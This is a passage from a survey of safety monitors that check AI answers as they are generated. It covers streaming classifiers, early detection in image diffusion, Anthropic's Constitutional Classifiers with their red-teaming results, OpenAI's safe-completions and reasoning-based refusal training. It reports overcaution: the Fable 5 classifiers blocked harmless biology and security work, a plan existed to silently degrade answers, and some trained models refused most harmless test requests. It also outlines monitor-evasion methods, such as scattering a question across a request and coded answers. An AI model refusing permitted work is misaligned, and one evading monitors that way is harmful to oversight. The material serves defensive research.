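On English answers, the largest model's average F1 was 83.9% for the whole-answer version and 81.1% for the streaming version. For the middle-sized model, the averages were 83.7% and 81.8%. The differences in Chinese and other languages were similar. These averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which an operator could not know in advance. The largest streaming model scored almost six points lower than its whole-answer counterpart on one benchmark and nearly five points lower on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

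Yu and colleagues ran both versions sentence by sentence. On their benchmark, which includes written-out reasoning, the whole-answer version flagged 45.4% of safe answers at some point, and the streaming version flagged 12.6%. But the streaming version was slower to catch unsafe answers. On another benchmark, it caught 33.8% of them by the end of the first sentence, compared with 64.1% for the whole-answer version.

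### Early stops and premature ones

The Qwen team also tested when the monitor first raises an alarm, using 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the first alarm fell within that sentence. However, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues note in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that the marked sentence is the opening sentence of the answer in 91% of the examples. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first word of every answer would therefore have scored better.

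To check whether monitors stop answers too early, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers and compared its position with where each monitor stopped. Both the streaming content monitor and Qwen3Guard stopped near the beginning more often than the human labels justified. The researchers, who propose a rival method, attribute this to a reliance on keywords.

Stopping an answer before the harm appears is the best possible result if the answer would have become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues built their monitor, StreamGuard, to do this. For each unfinished answer in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and a safety classifier scored the 16 completed answers. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. It missed 4.9% of the 813 unsafe answers, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode missed 7.9%. The two monitors falsely flagged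 about the same share of safe XSTest answers (4.5% and 4.6%).

This kind of forecast predicts what those four models would write. If the model in use is more likely than they are to abandon a harmful answer or refuse, the monitor will overestimate the danger.

### When the beginning or the parts mislead

Suppose a museum asks for a display panel about propaganda against immigrants. The answer opens with a quotation claiming that newcomers carry disease and that no decent town should let them in. The second sentence explains that the quotation comes from a leaflet landlords printed in 1902, and the third cites hospital records that disprove it. A monitor that halts at the fourth harmful word could stop the answer before the quotation ends, although the next sentence would have shown that the answer was harmless.

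FineHarm prepares a monitor poorly for this answer. The model that marked its sentences could read the whole answer and recognize the quotation as harmless, but a monitor partway through the text cannot. If the model marked the quotation as harmful anyway, the filter removed the answer. Qwen3Guard's labels suit this case better, because the text counts as safe for now if more than 15% of the continuations put the quotation in context. StreamGuard's target would also be moderate, for example 0.25 if 4 of the 16 continuations endorsed the leaflet and scored 1 while the others scored 0.

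In the museum case, the monitor should wait, because the next sentence can change what a quotation means and seeing the quotation briefly on its own does a reader little harm. But no later sentence makes working instructions less useful. One answer in FineHarm, for example, condemns breaking into email accounts both before and after explaining how to do it. Operators therefore have reason to require more evidence before stopping an insult than before stopping a set of instructions.

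If a user asks only for a villain's speech, waiting for more of the answer would not help a monitor judge it. The answer might contain no sign that it is fiction, so the monitor would also have to read the request, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do.

Suppose a user wants to surprise a former colleague, and an assistant with web access lists the time of her gym class, the street where she parks, the evenings when her flatmate works and the unlit path to her door. Any one of these facts could appear in a harmless answer, but a stalker could use them together to work out when and where to find her alone.

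A count of harmful words can miss an answer that is harmful only as a whole. If no word scores above 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the count stays at zero no matter how many facts the answer adds. The monitor does take earlier text into account, so the fourth fact could score higher than it would alone. But FineHarm provides little training on such cases, because its filter also removed harmful answers in which no single sentence was harmful. The high scores on FineHarm are therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would judge the museum panel or the colleague's week.

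In this case, the monitor has to judge all the text so far repeatedly as the answer is written, and once more when it is complete. The service also has to withhold the answer until that final check, because if it stopped at the fourth fact, the user would already have seen the other three. An arrangement that uses less computation could fail. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that scores every token and passes only flagged text to a slower model that reasons about it. If none of the four facts raises a flag, the slower model never receives the answer.

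### What it costs to wait for a sentence

Waiting for one sentence need not delay the answer much. Yu and colleagues hold each sentence back while their monitor checks it and the generative model writes the next one. In a simulation with checks about ten tokens apart, pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to an average answer. Checking while it kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, although the user also has to wait for the first sentence. Across five benchmarks, the monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point.

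Such quick checks leave no time for the monitor to reason in words, but this may not matter much for answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a monitor that scores text immediately with a larger one that reasons first. The immediate monitor did slightly better on answers, with an average F1 of 77.3% compared with 76.6%, and was about 150 times faster. The reasoning monitor did better on requests, with 78.7% compared with 75.9%. Na suggests that harm is usually explicit in an answer, while a request may require the monitor to work out what the user intends.

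### Checking a picture before it is finished

Most current image generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, often over 50 steps. All parts of the picture become clearer together, so an early check has to judge a blurred version of the whole picture rather than a finished part of it. Services can easily hide the intermediate pictures, so stopping early mainly saves computing time, whereas with text it can also keep harmful words from the user.

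The generator does provide a kind of forecast. The noisy picture at a given step is a mixture of the clean picture x₀ and noise ε:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

Here a is known and grows from near 0 to near 1 as the noise disappears. At each step the generator predicts the noise, and solving the equation for x₀ gives an estimate of the finished picture. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this estimate to score a picture's safety before it is complete. For a comparable forecast, StreamGuard's training needed 16 sampled continuations. Early estimates can be useful because the first steps settle much of the picture. According to *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), changing the prompt in later steps leaves most of the picture's character unchanged.

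The earliest detection in these studies is the least convincing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a classifier on the noise that the generator predicts at step 5 of 50, and report an average accuracy of 92.5%. But they labelled each example by whether its prompt came from a set of prompts for inappropriate images or a set of ordinary photo captions, and nobody checked whether each picture was unsafe. The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish the two sets of prompts rather than safe and unsafe pictures.

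Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *FlowGuard* by labelling the finished pictures, and people labelled the test set. Diffusion usually works on a compressed form of the picture, and decoding it fully at every check is slow, so they replaced the decoder with a simple linear formula that produces a small, rough image. This cut decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. They then blurred away some of the noise and trained a classifier on late steps first, then on noisier ones.

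At step 20 of 50, the classifier's F1 score for unsafe pictures was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures. Its average F1 rose as the noise cleared, from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end.

The comparison with other detectors is less reliable. Two of them flagged every picture from one generator, yet their accuracies were 50.1% and 44.8%, which is impossible if both judged the same pictures.

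Stopping at step 20 saves 60% of the steps for each flagged picture. On Stable Diffusion 3, one of the generators used in training, the published figures imply that the classifier would also stop about 8% of safe pictures. That rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the test prompts all came from a collection about toxic content. The test also covers only one broad class of unsafe images. Harm that depends on a small detail, such as the words on a sign or the identity of a face, would probably be harder to detect at step 20. Noise still hides fine detail at that point, and the blurring removes more of it.

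## Anthropic's classifiers that read the request and the answer together

Researchers have mostly tested monitors that check unfinished text, such as Qwen3Guard, on fixed collections of answers. Anthropic has also run its monitors on real conversations, paid people to try to break them, and redesigned them as attackers found ways around them.

### One classifier for the request and one for the answer

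In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal attacks, in which one prompting method gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. An untrained person would need many correct answers to make such a weapon, so an attack that works on only one question is much less useful.

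Anthropic's system has two external monitors. One judges the request before Claude answers. The other scores the answer at every token and halts it if the score passes a threshold. Both are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for instance, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for the items on the list, and the researchers translate and reword them for variety. To cover a new danger, they can change the list and generate new examples.

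The answer classifier learns from one label for each complete answer, but in use it has to give a score at every token. If sₜ is its score at token t, its prediction during training is

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token's score affects the loss directly, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the classifier works in use, because one high score is enough to halt an answer.

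In the main automated test, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the attack success rate on 10,000 synthetic prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

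Sharma and colleagues also looked at what a user would have read before each halt, because a halt can come too late. The system failed to block 3.3% of the attacks, and in another 1.17% it halted the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

The researchers also measured what each classifier contributed, using prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier prototype. With only Claude's safety training, 14% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The request classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but the answer classifier still stopped three-quarters of the attacks that remained. The comparison doesn't show how well the answer classifier would have done alone.

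### What human attackers found

In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, 183 active participants looked for weaknesses in a prototype by trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months and could earn up to $15,000. Nobody found an attack that produced answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

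One report looked like a complete success until the team traced it to a programming error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Even a perfect monitor only helps if the service stops sending text when the monitor flags it.

Anthropic then opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal attack. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, which would have helped them more than any feedback a real attacker is likely to get. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company can update a deployed system when it notices an attack.

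### Why the answer could not be judged alone

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker can scatter a harmful question through a long, otherwise innocent request, so that its meaning becomes clear only when the model puts the pieces together. An attacker can also have the model write in coded language, so that the answer looks harmless to a monitor that hasn't seen what the code words stand for.

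In both cases, the evidence is split between the request and the answer, so neither classifier has all of it. The original team had foreseen part of the problem and trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code. But if an attacker got a code past that classifier, the answer classifier had no way to read the coded answer.

Disguising an answer also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49.0% with the other. An attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore receive wrong instructions, but the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

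The new design replaces the separate judgements with an exchange classifier. It first evaluates the request, then processes the answer in small batches of tokens as the model generates it, keeping the request in context. Caching avoids reprocessing the whole conversation for each batch. The team found that their existing request classifier could already do this without special training.

People again tried to break each version. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two versions that came after the exchange classifier and need less compute.

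| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

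The exchange classifier had about half as many weaknesses per attempt as the separate classifiers, and about half as many refusals. Universal attacks were also harder to find. Red-teamers found one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours, compared with four against the separate classifiers after an average of 27 hours each.

The numbers are small, though. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 serious weaknesses about a quarter of the time. The old answer classifier was also a smaller model than the new exchange classifier, so some of the gain may come from using a more capable model. The two systems protected different versions of Claude too, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

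The stronger reason to judge the request and the answer together is that some coded answers can't be understood without the key in the request. Even a larger classifier would lack that key if it read only the answer.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on the doubtful cases

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the system it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the smaller classifier passes suspicious exchanges on instead of refusing them.

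If a full check takes 1 unit of compute, the smaller classifier takes a third of that, and a tenth of exchanges get the full check, the average per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The smaller classifier, which runs first, uses about 77% of this, so any further large saving had to come from that stage. The two-stage design, newer models and more efficient software together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

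None of the attacks found in the bounty programme was universal, but experts working outside it found universal attacks on the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of attacks found in a bounty programme is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined attacker can do.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the generating model's internal states. The model has already computed those states, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

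At each token the probe computes a score, zₜ, from the states in all the model's layers. A single odd token can produce a high score, so in training the researchers average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, so the probe still classifies the passage as harmless. If all 16 tokens score +1, the average is +1 and the estimated probability of harm is 73%. The probe therefore needs fairly consistent evidence over a short stretch of text. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

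Training such a probe raises the same difficulty as training other monitors on unfinished text. Imagine two answers with the same harmless beginning, only one of which turns harmful. If every token carries the label of its whole answer, the shared beginning counts as harmful once and harmless once, and training pushes its score towards 50%. Li and colleagues dealt with this by labelling individual words. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position t by

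wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ)

where the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange. A position with an average score of +4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with −4. In an answer that turns harmful, the probe can thus give the innocent beginning a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty. This is appropriate for a monitor that can end an answer with one mistake.

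The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, better than the smaller external classifier and almost as good as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. As in the tests of *Any-Depth Alignment*, an alarm at any point counted as a successful defence, so the true attack success rate may be higher.

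### What the final system saved

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. During December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which runs alongside the live service. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared roughly a hundred exchanges for each one flagged.

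The system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The same post reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That overstates the drop, because the 0.38% came from a few extra refusals in a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the reduction about a third. The exchange classifier without a probe refused even less, at 0.038%, so the probe's main benefit is that it takes little compute.

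Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. Nobody found a universal attack. The system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses per attempt of the four tested, but a second discovery would have doubled that rate to about 10 per million, above the exchange classifier's 8.9. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute needed without making the system much less robust, but weaker evidence that it made the system more robust.

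### Why independent errors matter

A probe on the writing model's states is a self-check in the sense used here, while the Haiku classifier is an external monitor. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores these two gave to attacks and found that they agreed less closely than the scores of two external classifiers did. They conclude that the probe's errors are more independent. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining two external classifiers helped only modestly.

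Independence matters because a second check helps only with attacks that the first one misses. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √( m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂) )

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 3.7% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.8, which is hardly better than using one check. These correlations are illustrative, because the researchers measured agreement between the checks' scores, not between their misses.

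A company that can run both a self-check and an external monitor therefore has less need to choose between them. An external monitor may be slightly more accurate on its own, but once one is in place, adding a self-check that needs little extra compute could help more than adding a second external monitor. The usual objection to self-checks is that a prompt that fools the model when it writes an answer may also fool it when it checks that answer. This objection is weaker when the external monitor tends to make different mistakes.

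The reason the mistakes differ is less clear. The two external classifiers were language models fine-tuned to read text, while the probe was a simple formula applied to the internal states of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The difference in method or in model might explain the result, even if a model's internal states hold no special information about its own writing. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the states of another model of the same size as it reads the exchange. If that probe's errors were just as independent, the benefit would come from using probes in general, not from having a model check its own output.

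Anthropic also says that a model's internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. The red-teaming doesn't settle this, because participants could attack only the combined system, not the probe alone.

The order of the two stages also limits the benefit. If the probe gives an attack a very low score, the external classifier never receives it and cannot correct the mistake. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, far more than the 0.05% that is refused, so attacks with borderline scores can still reach the classifier. Running both checks on every exchange would close this gap but give up most of the saving.

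### Blocked biology and security work on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it considered too dangerous for general use without stronger safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development.

Most of these classifiers, when triggered, caused the service to pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. This is an alternative to halting, resetting and backtracking. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

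At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had tuned them to be cautious. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal attack, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered many more subjects.

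Users soon complained about how harmless requests were handled. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" and being switched to the weaker model, though Fable later answered the question normally. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports, including one from a user whose request for help with a security architect's résumé failed and one from a user who wanted to use Fable on laboratory management software. These are individual complaints, so we can't tell from them how common such errors were.

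*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable's score on GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. A fall that large suggests that many blocked questions earned no credit, since Opus 4.8 should have answered a good number of them correctly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

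The classifier for AI development drew a different complaint, because Anthropic had planned to make Fable's answers worse when it triggered, without telling the user. Users would not have known that a safeguard had acted, so nobody outside the company could have counted the false positives. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched to a visible handover within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

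Much of the overblocking was intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than before. At launch, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier.

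Checking answers should in principle reduce this kind of error, because an ordinary explanation of protein is plainly harmless when read. But it can't help if the classifier's rules prohibit nearly the whole subject. Anthropic therefore rewrote those rules, the biology constitution, to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, handovers in biology fell by about 85%. In August Fable could help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research.

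The cybersecurity restrictions first became tighter. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a report that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Its tests found that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so Anthropic concluded that the attack had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Fable returned on 1 July.

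After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories of work its security classifiers try to separate. The classifiers should block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as breaking into a client's systems to test their defences. They should allow many low-risk tasks, though the safety margin still catches a large share of them, and ordinary work such as debugging and analysing logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but its classifiers still fire more often than those of Opus 5.

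Better classifiers can't resolve every case, because a security tester and a criminal may need the same answer to the same request. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, so Anthropic has begun to check users as well. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, offers vetted professionals three levels of access with less blocking, and a similar programme covers the life sciences. A classifier may still interrupt malware analysis by a security researcher who doesn't have this access.

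## Training better answers instead of checking drafts

A classifier that cannot tell a security tester from a criminal has to block both or serve both. A developer can instead train the model to write an answer that helps the tester and is of little use to the criminal, which leaves less for a run-time check to catch. OpenAI has trained its models this way since GPT-5, released in August 2025, and calls the method safe-completions.

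OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which announced the method, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to set off a firework display. The user may be planning a show, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI calls such requests dual-use, and a model trained only to comply or refuse has to guess the user's purpose.

That guess can depend on the wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on refusals, two questions that requested the same figures about the firing circuit for a pyrotechnic charge. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give figures even for the question o3 answered. Instead, it pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a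 checklist for the supplier and a circuit model without numbers.

### How the training scores an answer

OpenAI gives a reasoning model a safety-related request along with the written policy on that subject, and records the model's reasoning and answer. It then removes the policy from the prompt and uses the request, reasoning and answer for supervised fine-tuning, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general answers to restricted requests that leave out actionable detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

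In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores each answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer that complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score can be high because the answer does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative, but refusing does not in itself raise it.

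Suppose that, for the firework question, a full set of figures scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and an answer like GPT-5's scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 for both the figures and the bare refusal, and 0.6 for GPT-5's answer. It also means that an answer with a safety score of 0 earns 0, however helpful it is. If OpenAI averaged the scores instead, a fully helpful but severely dangerous answer would still earn 0.5.

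This training is weaker against mild violations. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.8 would get a reward of 0.8, more than GPT-5's compliant answer. Whether the model learns to commit mild violations therefore depends on how sharply they lower the safety score.

OpenAI also had to change the policy itself. The rules on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions, but now depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. The request still matters, because a user who states an intention to harm someone gets a refusal, even for general information that the policy otherwise allows.

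Young's harm horizon is the point in an answer past which training has no signal. A safe answer about fireworks and a dangerous one may begin alike and differ only in the figures they give four paragraphs later, so the horizon should lie at least that far into the answer. That is a reason to expect this training to affect more than the first few words. This is a prediction from the theory, and the published results for safe-completions concern finished answers.

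### Fewer failures and milder ones

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

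In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left its safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The researchers also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgement | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
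|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A run-time check doesn't make the unsafe answers it misses any less harmful.

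The gain in helpfulness is partly due to how the automatic grader scores refusals. The largest increase, more than one point on a scale of 1 to 4, was on malicious prompts. The grader gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2, so much of the increase may come from more informative refusals, which refusal training could also teach. In the controlled comparison, the gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small.

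Independent tests give less support to the idea that general answers are a safe middle course. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, had the highest average score for helpfulness without harm, at 0.56 out of 1. Across all the models, however, the grader marked 58% of general answers to dual-use prompts as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. The share was 19% when a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

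Models may reserve general answers for the riskiest requests, which would make such answers look worse than they are. The grader, another language model, was also imprecise on dual-use prompts, where its harm scores differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 3. Even so, leaving out the steps clearly does not always make an answer safe, since an explanation of why a lock fails can be as useful to a burglar as instructions for opening it.

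Uppaal and colleagues then took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of response would be appropriate, without showing it its earlier answer. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could recognize the limit it had exceeded when writing. The question itself may have made the model more cautious, but these are the kind of failures that a self-check on the partial output is most likely to catch.

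### Deciding in writing before the reply

Safe-completions build on an earlier method for reasoning models, whose train of thought users normally don't see. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the step of generating answers with the policy in the prompt, then training the model on those answers with the policy removed. Earlier methods had used written policies only to label training examples. In OpenAI's example, o1 received a disguised request for help with avoiding the police, worked out its meaning in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused. o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting adversarial prompts and at answering harmless requests.

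*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) applies written assessment to two small open models and to conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. Before each reply, the model writes one line on what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a second line with the decision to comply or refuse. Ordinary safety training leaves this decision implicit in opening words such as "I cannot". *ShallowDefend* puts an explicit decision, which a program can read, in the same influential position.

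The researchers built each practice conversation from a request already labeled harmful or harmless. The model earns a reward of 1 if its last decision matches that label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In a second version, a classifier judges the reply instead, and the model may also choose to redirect the user to something safer.

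The first column of the table averages results over five sets of harmful conversations, one of which consists of attacks written by people. XSB is a set of harmless requests like those in XSTest.

| Model | Safe replies, all five sets | Safe replies, attacks by people | Overrefusal, XSTest | Overrefusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, reward for the decision | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
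| Llama, reward from a classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, reward for the decision | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen, reward from a classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

*ShallowDefend* describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. That description is reasonable for ordinary conversation, where the decision reward lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.20 to 5.86 and raised Qwen's from 6.08 to 7.36. It is hard to accept for the two overrefusal sets, since both models trained with that reward refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. The harmless training conversations came from a general collection of dialogues, which probably contains few alarming requests. Making the model choose between complying and refusing also brings back the dilemma that safe-completions were meant to avoid.

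The decision line matters more than the assessment before it. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, the trained Llama model did worse than the original on human-written attacks. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less, but it increased overrefusal.

Deliberative alignment and *ShallowDefend* both make the model think about the request before it writes any of the answer. Any resulting refusal is therefore request-level by the definition used here, however carefully the model reasoned.

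### Reviewing a planned answer

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking an output. Its model first summarizes, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give, even if that answer would be harmful. It then compares the summary with safety policies and writes the reply, which is the only part the user sees. As with the reset token, the idea is that the purpose of a disguised request may become clear only when the model tries to answer it.

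After supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 such examples, the average attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35% to 4%, and overrefusal on XSTest fell from 6.4% to 2.8%. Having Llama Guard check the original model's finished answers lowered the attack success rate only to 13%. The review made a Qwen model take about a third longer on mathematics problems, but a version that learned to skip it for ordinary questions was almost as fast as the original.

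Whether this counts as checking a partial output depends on what the model reviews. Suppose a landlord asks for a firm letter to a tenant who owes two months' rent. The model plans a letter that states the debt, sets a deadline and warns that the landlord will change the locks on Friday, which is illegal in many places. The review can catch the threat before the landlord sees the letter. Because the request was innocent and the fault was in what the model had written, the model is checking its own output rather than the request.

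But the plan might list only an explanation of what happens if the tenant doesn't pay, which would pass the review. The model then writes the letter and includes the threat about the locks in the third paragraph, which nothing checks because the review is already over.

Reviewing a summary therefore checks a plan and does not count as checking a partial output. It can catch faults the model foresees but not those that arise during writing. If the model wrote the whole letter in its hidden reasoning, reviewed it and copied it out, the review would count, because the model would be judging the text the landlord would receive. That would be much like a reset with the draft hidden. Cao and colleagues considered using the complete answer but chose the summary to save computation.

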